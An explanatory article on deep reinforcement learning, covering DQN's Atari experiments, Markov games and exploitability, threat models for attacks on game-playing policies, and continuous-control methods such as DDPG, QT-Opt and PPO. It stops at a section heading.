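# Deep reinforcement learning from raw inputs, and how its policies fare against opponents that adapt

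## Reinforcement learning, fixed environments and opponents that learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, makes the decisions. Most early successes in reinforcement learning relied on people to first pick out the useful features of the input, such as the position of a ball. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, dropped that step in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They used a method they called deep Q-learning to train a network on seven Atari 2600 video games, giving it only the screen pixels, the score, a signal at the end of each game and the set of possible actions. It did better than every earlier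 method on six of the games and better than a human expert on three. Researchers have since applied the approach to simulated robots, physical machines and competitive games. In competitive games, unlike in those Atari games, the program faces an opponent who can study it and adapt.

### Pong with one player

Pong, one of the seven, is a simple version of table tennis. The learning system, or *agent*, moves the right-hand paddle. Everything else belongs to the *environment*, including the left-hand paddle, which a program inside the game controls. The environment's *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The console stores the state in 128 bytes of memory, but the agent normally receives only the screen, which is its *observation*. In a widely used research version, documented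 on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the screen is 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or about 100,000 numbers. At every step the agent picks one of six *actions*, either doing nothing or using some combination of left, right and the fire button. The *reward* is the change in score, which is 1 when the ball gets past the left paddle, −1 when it gets past the agent's own, and 0 otherwise.

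A single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so it does not fully describe the state of the game. Mnih and colleagues therefore treated the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state, though in practice they fed the network the last four frames. In the formulas below, *s* stands for a state in this wider sense.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

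$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a point that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that play stops at any given step.

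A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the game reached that state.

The *Q-value* of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value would need nothing more: it would simply take the action with the highest one. The Q-values obey the *Bellman equation*:

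$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The first term on the right is the immediate reward. The sum runs over every state $s'$ that might come next, weighting each by its probability, and the maximum selects the best action $a'$ available in that state. So the value of a move now depends on the value of the best move one step later. In Murphy's small example, an agent walks down a corridor of three squares and earns 1 for stepping off the far end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step forward is worth 1 from the last square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first. With $\gamma = 1$, a step back from the middle square is worth as much as a step forward, because the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later.

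The Bellman equation assumes that the transition rule and the reward function are the same in the millionth game as in the first. An environment where this is true is called a *fixed environment*. A fixed environment can still be unpredictable. One current version of Pong repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the new one, but the environment is still fixed because that probability never changes. The program that controls the opponent's paddle, on the left, also stays the same because it does not learn.

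### Pong with two players

The MDP no longer fits when a second learner replaces that program. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) observed that an MDP can include other players only as parts of the environment, with fixed behaviour, and proposed using Markov games, an extension of game theory, instead.

In a *two-player zero-sum Markov game*, both players observe the state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, $a$ for the first player and $b$ for the second. The next state is drawn from $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The first player receives $r(s,a,b)$ and the second receives $-r(s,a,b)$. Two-player Pong nearly fits this definition. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page for that version, the scorer gets 1 and the other player gets −1, but a player who fails to serve within two seconds loses a point that nobody gains. Ding, Su and colleagues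 (2022) treat the game as zero-sum in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*.

Write $\mu$ for the first player's policy, $\nu$ for the second's, and $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the return the first player can expect from the start of the game. The *best response* to $\mu$ is the $\nu$ that makes this number as low as possible. The *value of the game* is what the first player can secure even against a best response:

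$$V^* = \max_\mu \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu} = \min_\nu \max_\mu V^{\mu,\nu}$$

The two expressions differ in who has to commit first, and for these games they come to the same number. When both players have identical roles, as in Pong, that number is 0. *Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\mu) = V^* - \min_\nu V^{\mu,\nu}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even against any opponent, so that policy has exploitability 0. A player who picks rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has exploitability 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest. A player who always picks rock has the maximum exploitability, 1. Definitions vary, so it helps to check which one a published figure uses. Timbers, Lockhart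 and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the shortfall over the two players, while Ding and colleagues sum it.

### Frozen opponents and learning ones

Suppose the second player's policy $\nu$ never changes. The first player can then average over what the opponent will do:

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad r_\nu(s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, r(s,a,b)$$

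The opponent's action $b$ no longer appears on the left-hand sides. The transition rule and reward function depend only on $s$ and $a$, so they define an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equation holds unchanged. (If the frozen opponent has a memory, its contents become part of the state.) The best response to a frozen policy is therefore the optimal policy of a single-agent problem, and any method that can learn Atari games can be used to search for it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) base their attacks on this reduction in *Adversarial Policies*. Their attacker does not know $\nu$, and so does not know $P_\nu$, but it can learn by playing.

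Littman had already tried the idea on a toy soccer game played on a grid of 4 by 5 squares. One program learned by ordinary Q-learning against another learner of the same design. It then won 99.5 percent of its games against a random mover and 76.3 percent against a hand-written strategy. Littman froze the program and trained a challenger against it. The program won none of roughly 1,200 games against this challenger, a weakness that its earlier results had not shown. Q-learning settles on a single action in each state, and in this soccer game every attack of that kind has a perfect defence, much as paper defeats "always rock". Two programs that learned by a variant that plans for the worst case and can choose at random won 35.0 and 37.5 percent against their own challengers, where a perfect policy would have broken even.

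Researchers can compute an exact best response on a small grid, but not in a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, which has about $10^{160}$ decision points. In large games they can instead train an attacker and take its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked how tight this bound is in a simplified version of that poker game, using simple policies whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Their attacker found 98.9 percent of the available winnings against a player who acts at random, but only 69 percent against one who calls every bet. A trained attacker can even lose on average. Against one Pong agent of Ding and colleagues, the attacker averaged −1.72 points a game at its best. True exploitability cannot be negative, since an attacker that copied the agent would draw on average, so this attacker had not learned enough.

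Exploitability is also a crude measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs before it wins.

If the opponent also learns, its policy becomes $\nu_t$, which differs at each stage $t$ of training, and the averaged transition rule changes with it. For example, suppose a Pong player can aim for the corner or the centre, and the opponent at first misses 60 percent of corner shots and 30 percent of centre shots. Ignoring what follows a successful return, the corner shot is worth 0.6 and the centre shot 0.3. If the opponent then practises until it misses only 10 percent of corner shots, the centre shot becomes the better choice, even though the ball, the paddles and the screen have not changed. Experience from earlier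 games is now out of date, and the Q-values the agent was approaching are no longer correct. Two learners in rock-paper-scissors can keep cycling through the three moves indefinitely as each adapts to the other. In theory, the environment would be fixed again if the state included the opponent's weights and its learning procedure. But the agent cannot observe those weights, and it would need data from many complete training runs of its opponent to learn how they change.

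An agent can be called *adaptive* because its weights change in response to reward during training, or because it changes how it plays after deployment in response to what has happened since its release. Murphy's overview distinguishes an agent's internal state, which changes at every step, from the parameters of its policy, which a learning algorithm updates more slowly. A frozen agent still updates its state but no longer updates its parameters. It reacts to events in the game, and with some memory it can react to how the opponent has played in that game. But its rule for reacting doesn't change, and its memory normally clears when a new game starts, so it can lose to the same trick a hundred times and remain just as vulnerable to it. A human player would notice the trick within a few games. There are good reasons to freeze an agent. Gleave and colleagues describe it as standard practice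 in safety-critical systems, where engineers validate a model and do not want retraining to introduce new faults. Most of the game-playing agents that researchers have attacked had stopped learning after extensive training.

### What an attacker may change

A *threat model* states what an attacker can see, query and change. Research on reinforcement learning uses three main threat models, and a result under one does not carry over to the others.

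The most heavily studied kind of attack alters the agent's observations. In Pong, the attacker would change pixel values on their way from the console to the network, while the ball stays where it is. The attacker usually has to keep the change small, for instance by staying under a cap for each pixel. Even so, the attacker is in a powerful position, because such an attack requires real-time access to the agent, as *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out. The attacker may not need access to the agent's weights. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who build a replica of the target, work out their perturbations on the replica and rely on these to fool the original. The size of the cap matters more than it does for an image classifier, because errors compound over a game. *Reward-Preserving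 Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that too strong an attack can make the task unsolvable, and a defeat under those conditions reveals little about the policy.

The attacker can instead alter the physics, meaning the transition rule $P$. For example, the ball might speed up or a sideways push might deflect it, and the agent observes the result accurately. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues, a second network learns to apply such disturbances while the first learns to cope with them. The environment must have what *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) calls "levers", or ways for the attacker to change it, which are easy to provide in a simulator and much harder outside one. A milder version makes a single lasting change to the surroundings, which requires no access to the agent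 and can also happen by accident.

Finally, the attacker may have only the powers of an ordinary opponent. It chooses the actions $b$ but cannot change the rules of the game, and the agent's screen accurately shows a legal position. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case for most deployed systems. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of its camera image or make a building vanish. Their attacker can play against the frozen victim any number of times and observe its actions, but has no access to its weights. Exploitability, as defined above, applies only to this setting because it concerns the best legal opponent. A policy with an exploitability of 0 could still play very badly when someone tampers with its pixels.

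Evidence on how trained policies hold up comes in several forms. Benchmark scores measure performance against the opponents and levels in the test, and as Littman's soccer player illustrates, they can reveal little about how a policy will do against the next opponent. Controlled tests change one feature of a game, with no adversary present, and so can identify what a policy depends on. Theorems cover every possible opponent, but mostly for games small enough to write out as a table. A trained attack that wins shows that the agent can be beaten under that threat model, whereas one that fails may only have needed longer training. Matches between programs rank them relative to one another, and the ranking can change with the choice of entrants. Human opponents can change plan after a few games, which frozen programs cannot, but there are never many of them, and they may miss a weakness that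 a computer search would find.

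## The Atari experiments and how deep Q-learning works

### Why researchers distrusted the combination

Neural networks had one famous early success in reinforcement learning: TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s. It trained a small network through self-play to estimate how good each position was, and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues recount that many researchers decided backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice expose the program to a wide range of positions and make values change smoothly from one position to the next. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

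There was also a mathematical reason for doubt. Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target that includes another of the agent's estimates. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table can change one without affecting the others, but estimates in a network share weights, so changing one also changes others, possibly including the one in the target.

A standard example uses a single weight, *w*. Suppose the estimated value of one situation is *w*, and the next situation, which always follows it, has an estimated value of 2*w*. The game then ends, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 2*w*, or 1.98*w*. Moving a tenth of the way from *w* to that target gives 1.098*w*, which also raises the second estimate and therefore the next target. Repeating the update makes *w* grow by about 10 percent each time,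 without limit. If the agent updated the second situation equally often, those updates would shrink *w* faster than the others increased it. So the estimates diverge only because the training data contain the situations in the wrong proportions. That can easily happen in *off-policy* learning, where the agent learns about one policy from data produced by another. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of playing as well as possible while the agent is still making mistakes and trying random actions.

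After results of this kind, most researchers turned to linear functions of hand-picked features, which came with better guarantees. Neural fitted Q-learning, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005, was an exception and the nearest forerunner of deep Q-learning. It works in rounds, as Martin (2020) explains in the university lecture *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the program computes a target for every stored transition, then fits the network to those fixed targets. This is more stable, but each round takes more computation as the stored data grows. Researchers had also applied the method to camera images, but they first trained a separate network to compress each image into a short code. That compression did not depend on reward, so it could discard a small detail that mattered, such as a ball. Riedmiller also co-wrote the 2013 paper, whose network was trained as a whole,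 from pixels to Q-values.

### From the screen to an action

The agent's program converts each screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and crops it to an 84-by-84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The crop was needed only because the graphics-card software required square images. The program then stacks the four most recent squares, so the network receives 28,224 numbers.

The network is *convolutional*, meaning that its first layers slide small patterns of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time. Each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A filter uses the same weights everywhere, so one that detects a ball in one corner can detect it in any other. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to those maps, and a third layer of 256 units combines information from the whole screen.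 After each of these layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. The final layer has one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. For a game with six actions, the network has about 680,000 weights.

Each output is the network's estimate of one action's Q-value. Some earlier designs took the action as an input and ran the network once for every action, whereas a deep Q-network (DQN) evaluates all the actions in one pass. In a Pong rally from the 2015 version of the work, every action had an estimated value of about 0.7 while the ball was on its way to the agent's paddle. Shortly afterwards, with the paddle still out of position, "up" kept its high value while "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point.

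An agent that always took the highest-valued action might never discover that another was better. During training, the agent therefore follows an *epsilon-greedy* rule, picking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of the 10 million.

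### One update, with numbers

After each action, the agent stores a *transition*, which consists of what it saw, what it did, the reward, and what it saw next. The store, or *replay memory*, holds the most recent million frames of play. The program then draws 32 transitions at random and computes a target for each. With $\theta$ standing for the network's weights, the target is:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

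If the game ended on that transition, the target is just *r*. The target follows the Bellman equation, except that it uses the state that actually came next instead of averaging over every possible next state. The averaging happens gradually over many samples, so the agent never needs to know the transition rule.

Suppose the network currently gives the chosen action a value of 2.0. The reward was 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's highest value for the next state is 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, and the error is 3.97 − 2.0 = 1.97. Training aims to reduce the square of this error, here about 3.88, averaged over the 32 transitions. It does so by *gradient descent*, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error:

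$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_\theta Q$, measures how much the estimate would change if each weight changed a little, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which includes the factor of 2 from differentiating the square. If the step closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.197. The actions the agent did not take have no target, because it did not see what would have followed them. Their values may still shift, because they share weights with the action it took.

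Over many updates, information about rewards spreads backwards. When the agent wins a point in Pong, the action just before the point gains value. That raises the target for the action before it, and so on back to the shot that won the rally.

### What replay and the target network each fix

Most methods for training neural networks assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Data from a game in progress violate both assumptions. At 15 decisions a second, 32 consecutive transitions cover about two seconds of play and look nearly alike. The distribution also changes with the policy. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if moving left currently seems best, most new data will come from the left side of the screen. If moving right then seems best, the data shift to the right side. This feedback can trap the agent in a poor policy or make its estimates diverge.

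Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had tried with small networks two decades earlier, deals with both problems. Random draws break up the runs of similar frames, and the memory mixes data from many past policies. Replay also makes better use of each experience, since a program that adds one transition to a full memory and draws 32 at each step will use each transition about 32 times on average before overwriting it. The method relies on old transitions still describing the game correctly, which they do in a fixed environment but not against an opponent who has since changed strategy.

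Replay does not stop the target from moving whenever the weights change. In the worked update, the next screen looks almost the same as the current one, so a step that raises the first estimate by 0.197 may also raise the next state's value, say from 3.0 to 3.18. The target would then be 1 + 0.99 × 3.18, or about 4.15, and the error would fall only from 1.97 to 1.95. If the next state's value rose slightly more, the error would grow.

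In 2015 Mnih and colleagues published an expanded version of the work in *Nature*, under the title *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and added a *target network* to deal with this. It is a copy of the network with frozen weights $\theta^-$, and the program uses it only to compute targets:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

In the example, the target stays at 3.97 and the error falls to 1.77. Every 10,000 steps the program copies the current weights into the target network, and training continues towards new targets. This brings back the main feature of neural fitted Q-learning, fixed targets, without refitting the network to all the data in every round.

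For the 2015 paper, the researchers also tested what replay and the target network each contributed. They trained agents on five games with each part on or off, tried three learning rates for each combination, and reported the best result. In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the full method scored 317. It scored 241 without the target network, 10 without replay, and 3 without either. In Seaquest, a submarine game, removing the target network lowered the score more than removing replay did. The full method scored 2,894, compared with 1,003 without replay and 823 without the target network. These runs lasted only 10 million frames, a fifth of the length of the main experiment, but the differences are large enough to leave little doubt that both parts helped. Neither part comes with a proof that training will converge. In 2013 the researchers could report only that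 they had seen no divergence on any of their seven games.

### Seven games, then 49

In the 2013 experiment, an expert human player practised each game for about two hours, and the researchers took the median score. They scored the network by its average score over a fixed number of steps, with one action in twenty chosen at random. "Best earlier learner" below is the higher score from two linear methods that used hand-designed features.

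| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN (2013) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both linear methods on all seven games. The headline figure of six wins comes from a separate comparison with networks that an evolutionary algorithm produced. One of those networks, which used a hand-built object detector, scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, while DQN's best was 1,075.

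The network beat the human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, which reward quick reactions. At Seaquest, its score was 6 percent of the human's. Mnih and colleagues attributed its weakness at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

For the 2015 paper, DeepMind enlarged the network, gave it far more training and tested it on 49 games. Training on each game lasted 50 million decisions, according to CleanRL, a library of reference implementations. The paper calls these frames, but each decision lasted four frames of the console's output, so the total was 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. According to DeepMind's own summary, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's level on 29. In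 Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and send the ball behind it, where it could knock out bricks from the back.

### What people still supplied

The researchers preprocessed the inputs and modified the learning problem, though they did not tell the network what a ball or a submarine looked like. During training, they counted any gain in score as a reward of 1 and any loss as −1. Scores differ enormously between games, and without this clipping a single step size would not have suited all of them. But clipping also kept the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. In Space Invaders, a DQN in training received the same reward for hitting the valuable mother ship as for hitting any other alien. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari players with an evolutionary algorithm and left the rewards unclipped. Their best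 Space Invaders player hit the mother ship every time it appeared.

The agent also chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, which let it play about four times as many games with the same amount of computing. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink in time with the skipped frames, so the researchers switched to every third frame for that game. For the 2015 work they chose the other settings by an informal search on five of the games. The 2015 agents were given only the joystick positions that did something in the game they were playing, and treated the loss of a life as the end of a game during training.

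"One agent for many games" meant that the agent used the same design and settings for every game. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights, and the network trained on Pong could not play Breakout.

The Atari console is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always produce the same game. A player can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves. The evolved networks in the 2013 comparison did something close to this, which is why their scores came from a single game. DQN's occasional random actions made pure memorisation harder, and in 2015 each game also began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing. The version of Pong that sometimes repeats the previous action came later and disrupts memorised sequences throughout the game.

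### A rival with fixed features

The 2015 paper included one test of how much of this success came from deep learning. It replaced the network with a single linear layer that received the same pixels, and this version scored 3 in Breakout. A linear function of raw pixels is a weak baseline, and Liang, Machado and colleagues built a stronger one in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent calculated Q-values as a weighted sum of fixed features, which were the same for every game, and learned only the weights.

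They began with an older set of features that divides the screen into 224 tiles and records which colours appear in each, then added, one at a time, features for things that DQN's design makes easy to represent. In Pong, a linear agent using only the older features lost by 19 points on average. Features for the relative positions of colours, such as "a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one", let the agent win by 5, or by 11 with longer training. Features comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which capture motion, raised the margin to 19. Grouping neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs raised it to 20, which matches DQN's result in 2013.

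Across the 49 games, Liang and colleagues ran their agent 24 times on each and compared it with DQN's published scores:

| Comparison | Result for the shallow agent |
|---|---|
| Chance that a random run on a random game beats DQN | 41% |
| Games where its middle run beats DQN | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| Games where its best run beats DQN | 32 of 49 (65%) |
| Games where its middle run reaches 75% of human level | 20 (DQN: 29) |

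The 65 percent figure overstates the shallow agent's performance, because that agent had 24 attempts to DQN's one. The other rows may overstate DQN's. Its researchers trained it once per game, tested it every 4 million frames and reported the best set of weights they found, which can hide a later collapse. Liang and colleagues saw such collapses in their own agent, including in many runs of the driving game Up 'n Down that had been improving steadily. They judged a rigorous comparison impossible and concluded that their agent was competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse. However, it needed much less computation. On the same type of processor, it made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, compared with about 5 for DQN, although a graphics card would have made DQN far faster.

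The result suggests that much of DQN's advantage over older methods came from general properties of its design rather than from deep insights specific to each game. It detected small patterns anywhere on the screen and across several frames. But the researchers chose their features after seeing DQN work, and based them on its architecture. The features also depend on Atari graphics, in which a patch of one colour is often a whole object. Camera images have few such patches, so the case for a method that learns its own features is much stronger there.

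### Later Atari agents

The maximum in DQN's target tends to overestimate action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 instead of 0, and updates pass this excess on to earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) introduced Double DQN, which reduces this bias by having the current network pick the best next action and the target network supply its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in this example would be 0. In practice the target network is an older copy of the current one, so the bias shrinks but may not disappear.

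Rainbow, in 2017, combined this with five other improvements. It replayed transitions with large errors more often, estimated the value of a situation separately from the relative merits of the actions, and counted several real rewards before relying on an estimate. It also predicted the full spread of possible returns and explored by adding learned noise to the network's weights. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a model of the game that predicted rewards and values, and used it to search ahead before each move. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of what had become the standard set, though its hardest games took tens of billions of frames.

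Other researchers asked how little play an agent could learn from. The Atari 100K benchmark uses 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions per game, which is just under two hours of play, about as long as the human expert practised in 2013. By 2021 EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, had a median score above human level with this much play.

"Human level" here is a *human-normalised score*, on which random play is 0 percent and a human tester is 100:

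$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The 2013 network scored 577 percent on Breakout and 4 percent on Seaquest under the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The average of 290 percent is misleading because the network can barely play Seaquest, so researchers often report medians too. The human reference score for Pong has also risen, from a 3-point loss in 2013 to a 14.6-point win now.

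In 2026 researchers still use much of the original design. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) feeds its agents four stacked 84-by-84 greyscale frames. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the million-transition memory and updates the target network every 10,000 decisions. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests ways of sampling from the memory with DQN on 56 games.

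Agents also haven't mastered the hardest games under strict conditions. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten games on which progress had been slow. They allowed 200 million frames, the same budget as DQN, and used the version of the console that sometimes repeats an action. Wayfarer discovers longer skills on its own, such as crossing a room, and can then select each one as a single action. In the detective game Private Eye, one such skill leads to a gun that would otherwise take about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach. Wayfarer's median score was 69 percent of human level. It did better than Rainbow and about as well as DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside a learned model of the game and collects its data from several copies of the game at once. None of the agents achieved a positive score in Pitfall!,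 a jungle adventure. Agent57 had passed the human score on all ten games six years earlier, but with far more play, so whether Atari counts as solved depends on the budget.

*AtariBench* (2026) compared general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text as input, with reinforcement learning agents that had each trained on a single game. The specialised agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games. Each test lasted only 30 seconds, too short to involve much long-term planning, where the specialised agents have been weakest.

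### What a score against a fixed program can show

A high Atari score is good evidence that a method can learn useful behaviour from pixels and reward, and scores obtained under identical conditions can be used to rank methods. Scores are less informative about what a particular policy has learned. One of the evolved players of Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a bug in Q*bert that made the platforms blink and earned it almost a million points. From slightly different starts, the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 games. Its average score of 263,242 was typical of neither its high-scoring games nor its low-scoring ones. Even when a policy scores consistently, researchers have to change the game or alter the pixels to find out which features of the screen it relies on.

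In Pong, the agent trains against the fixed program that controls the left paddle, so it is searching for a best response to that one opponent. A 21–0 win, the highest possible score, shows that the search went well, but it is little evidence of how exploitable the policy is. A policy can even score higher than another while being more exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock wins every round against a program that always plays scissors, while an even mix of all three moves only breaks even, yet always playing rock is far more exploitable.

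## Results in other control problems, simulated and physical

### Choosing among infinitely many actions

A deep Q-network has one output for each action and picks the action with the largest output. This works for a joystick with at most 18 positions, but each joint of a robot arm accepts any force within a range, so there is no list of outputs to compare. Limiting each joint to a few settings still leaves many combinations. With three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, as Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. With eleven settings it has more than 19 million. Searching the full range of forces for the best action would be slow, because Q-learning would have to repeat the search for every action it chooses and every training target it computes.

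Lillicrap and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, avoided the search by training a second network. Their method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), has a *critic*, which takes a state and an action and estimates the Q-value, and an *actor*, $\mu$, which takes a state and outputs one action. The actor's output replaces the maximum in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \mu(s'; \phi^-); \theta^-\big)$$

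Here $\phi^-$ and $\theta^-$ are the weights of slowly changing copies of the actor and critic. The critic learns by reducing its squared error, as in DQN. The actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes with the action. Suppose the actor outputs a force of 0.2 in some state, and the critic's estimate for that state peaks at a force of 0.6. At 0.2 the estimate rises with force, so the program adjusts the actor's weights to make its output slightly larger. DDPG also uses a replay memory, and it explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. Its target networks move 0.1 percent of the way towards the current weights at every update, whereas DQN copies the weights at intervals.

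*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), which presents a successor to DDPG for control from images, describes the actor as approximating the action with the highest value. The approximation can be poor, because following the slope of the value function leads to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, give the example of a gripper above a bin. Moving towards any of several objects has a high value and moving towards the gaps between them has a low one, so the value function has many peaks. They also considered training an actor and a critic together too unstable at the scale they needed.

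QT-Opt has no actor, so the program chooses each action by search. It samples 64 candidates, scores them with the Q-network and keeps the best six. It then fits a bell curve to those six, samples 64 more candidates from the curve and scores them too. The search is approximate, but it can consider several peaks in the Q-values at once. The program uses the same search to compute training targets.

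Other methods adjust the policy directly. For a continuous action, the policy network typically outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve. A second network estimates $V(s)$, the return the current policy can expect from state $s$. After the agent has acted and collected a return $G$, the program changes the policy's weights as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(G - V(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

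An action becomes more likely if its return was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. For example, if the curve was centred on a force of 0.5 and the agent drew 0.7 and got a better return than expected, the centre moves towards 0.7. A3C, which DeepMind published in 2016, applies this idea with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. Their varied experience breaks up runs of similar data, as the replay memory does.

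Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, reuses each batch of experience for several updates but limits how far they can change the policy. Write $A$ for the advantage, $G - V(s)$, and $\rho$ for the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big)$$

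where $c$ is often 0.2 and "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. If a good action had a probability of 0.20, raising it to 0.24 increases the objective, but raising it further does not.

QT-Opt is still Q-learning because its targets contain a maximum over actions, which it approximates by search. DDPG is a close relative that trains an actor to choose the maximizing action. A3C and PPO are not Q-learning. They estimate the value of the current policy rather than the best possible one, and they need fresh data from the current policy. Lillicrap and colleagues noted that TRPO, PPO's predecessor, appeared to use data much less efficiently than DDPG. This matters most on physical robots, where experience is slow to collect, and less in fast simulators, where discarded data is quickly replaced.

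### Control from images in simulation

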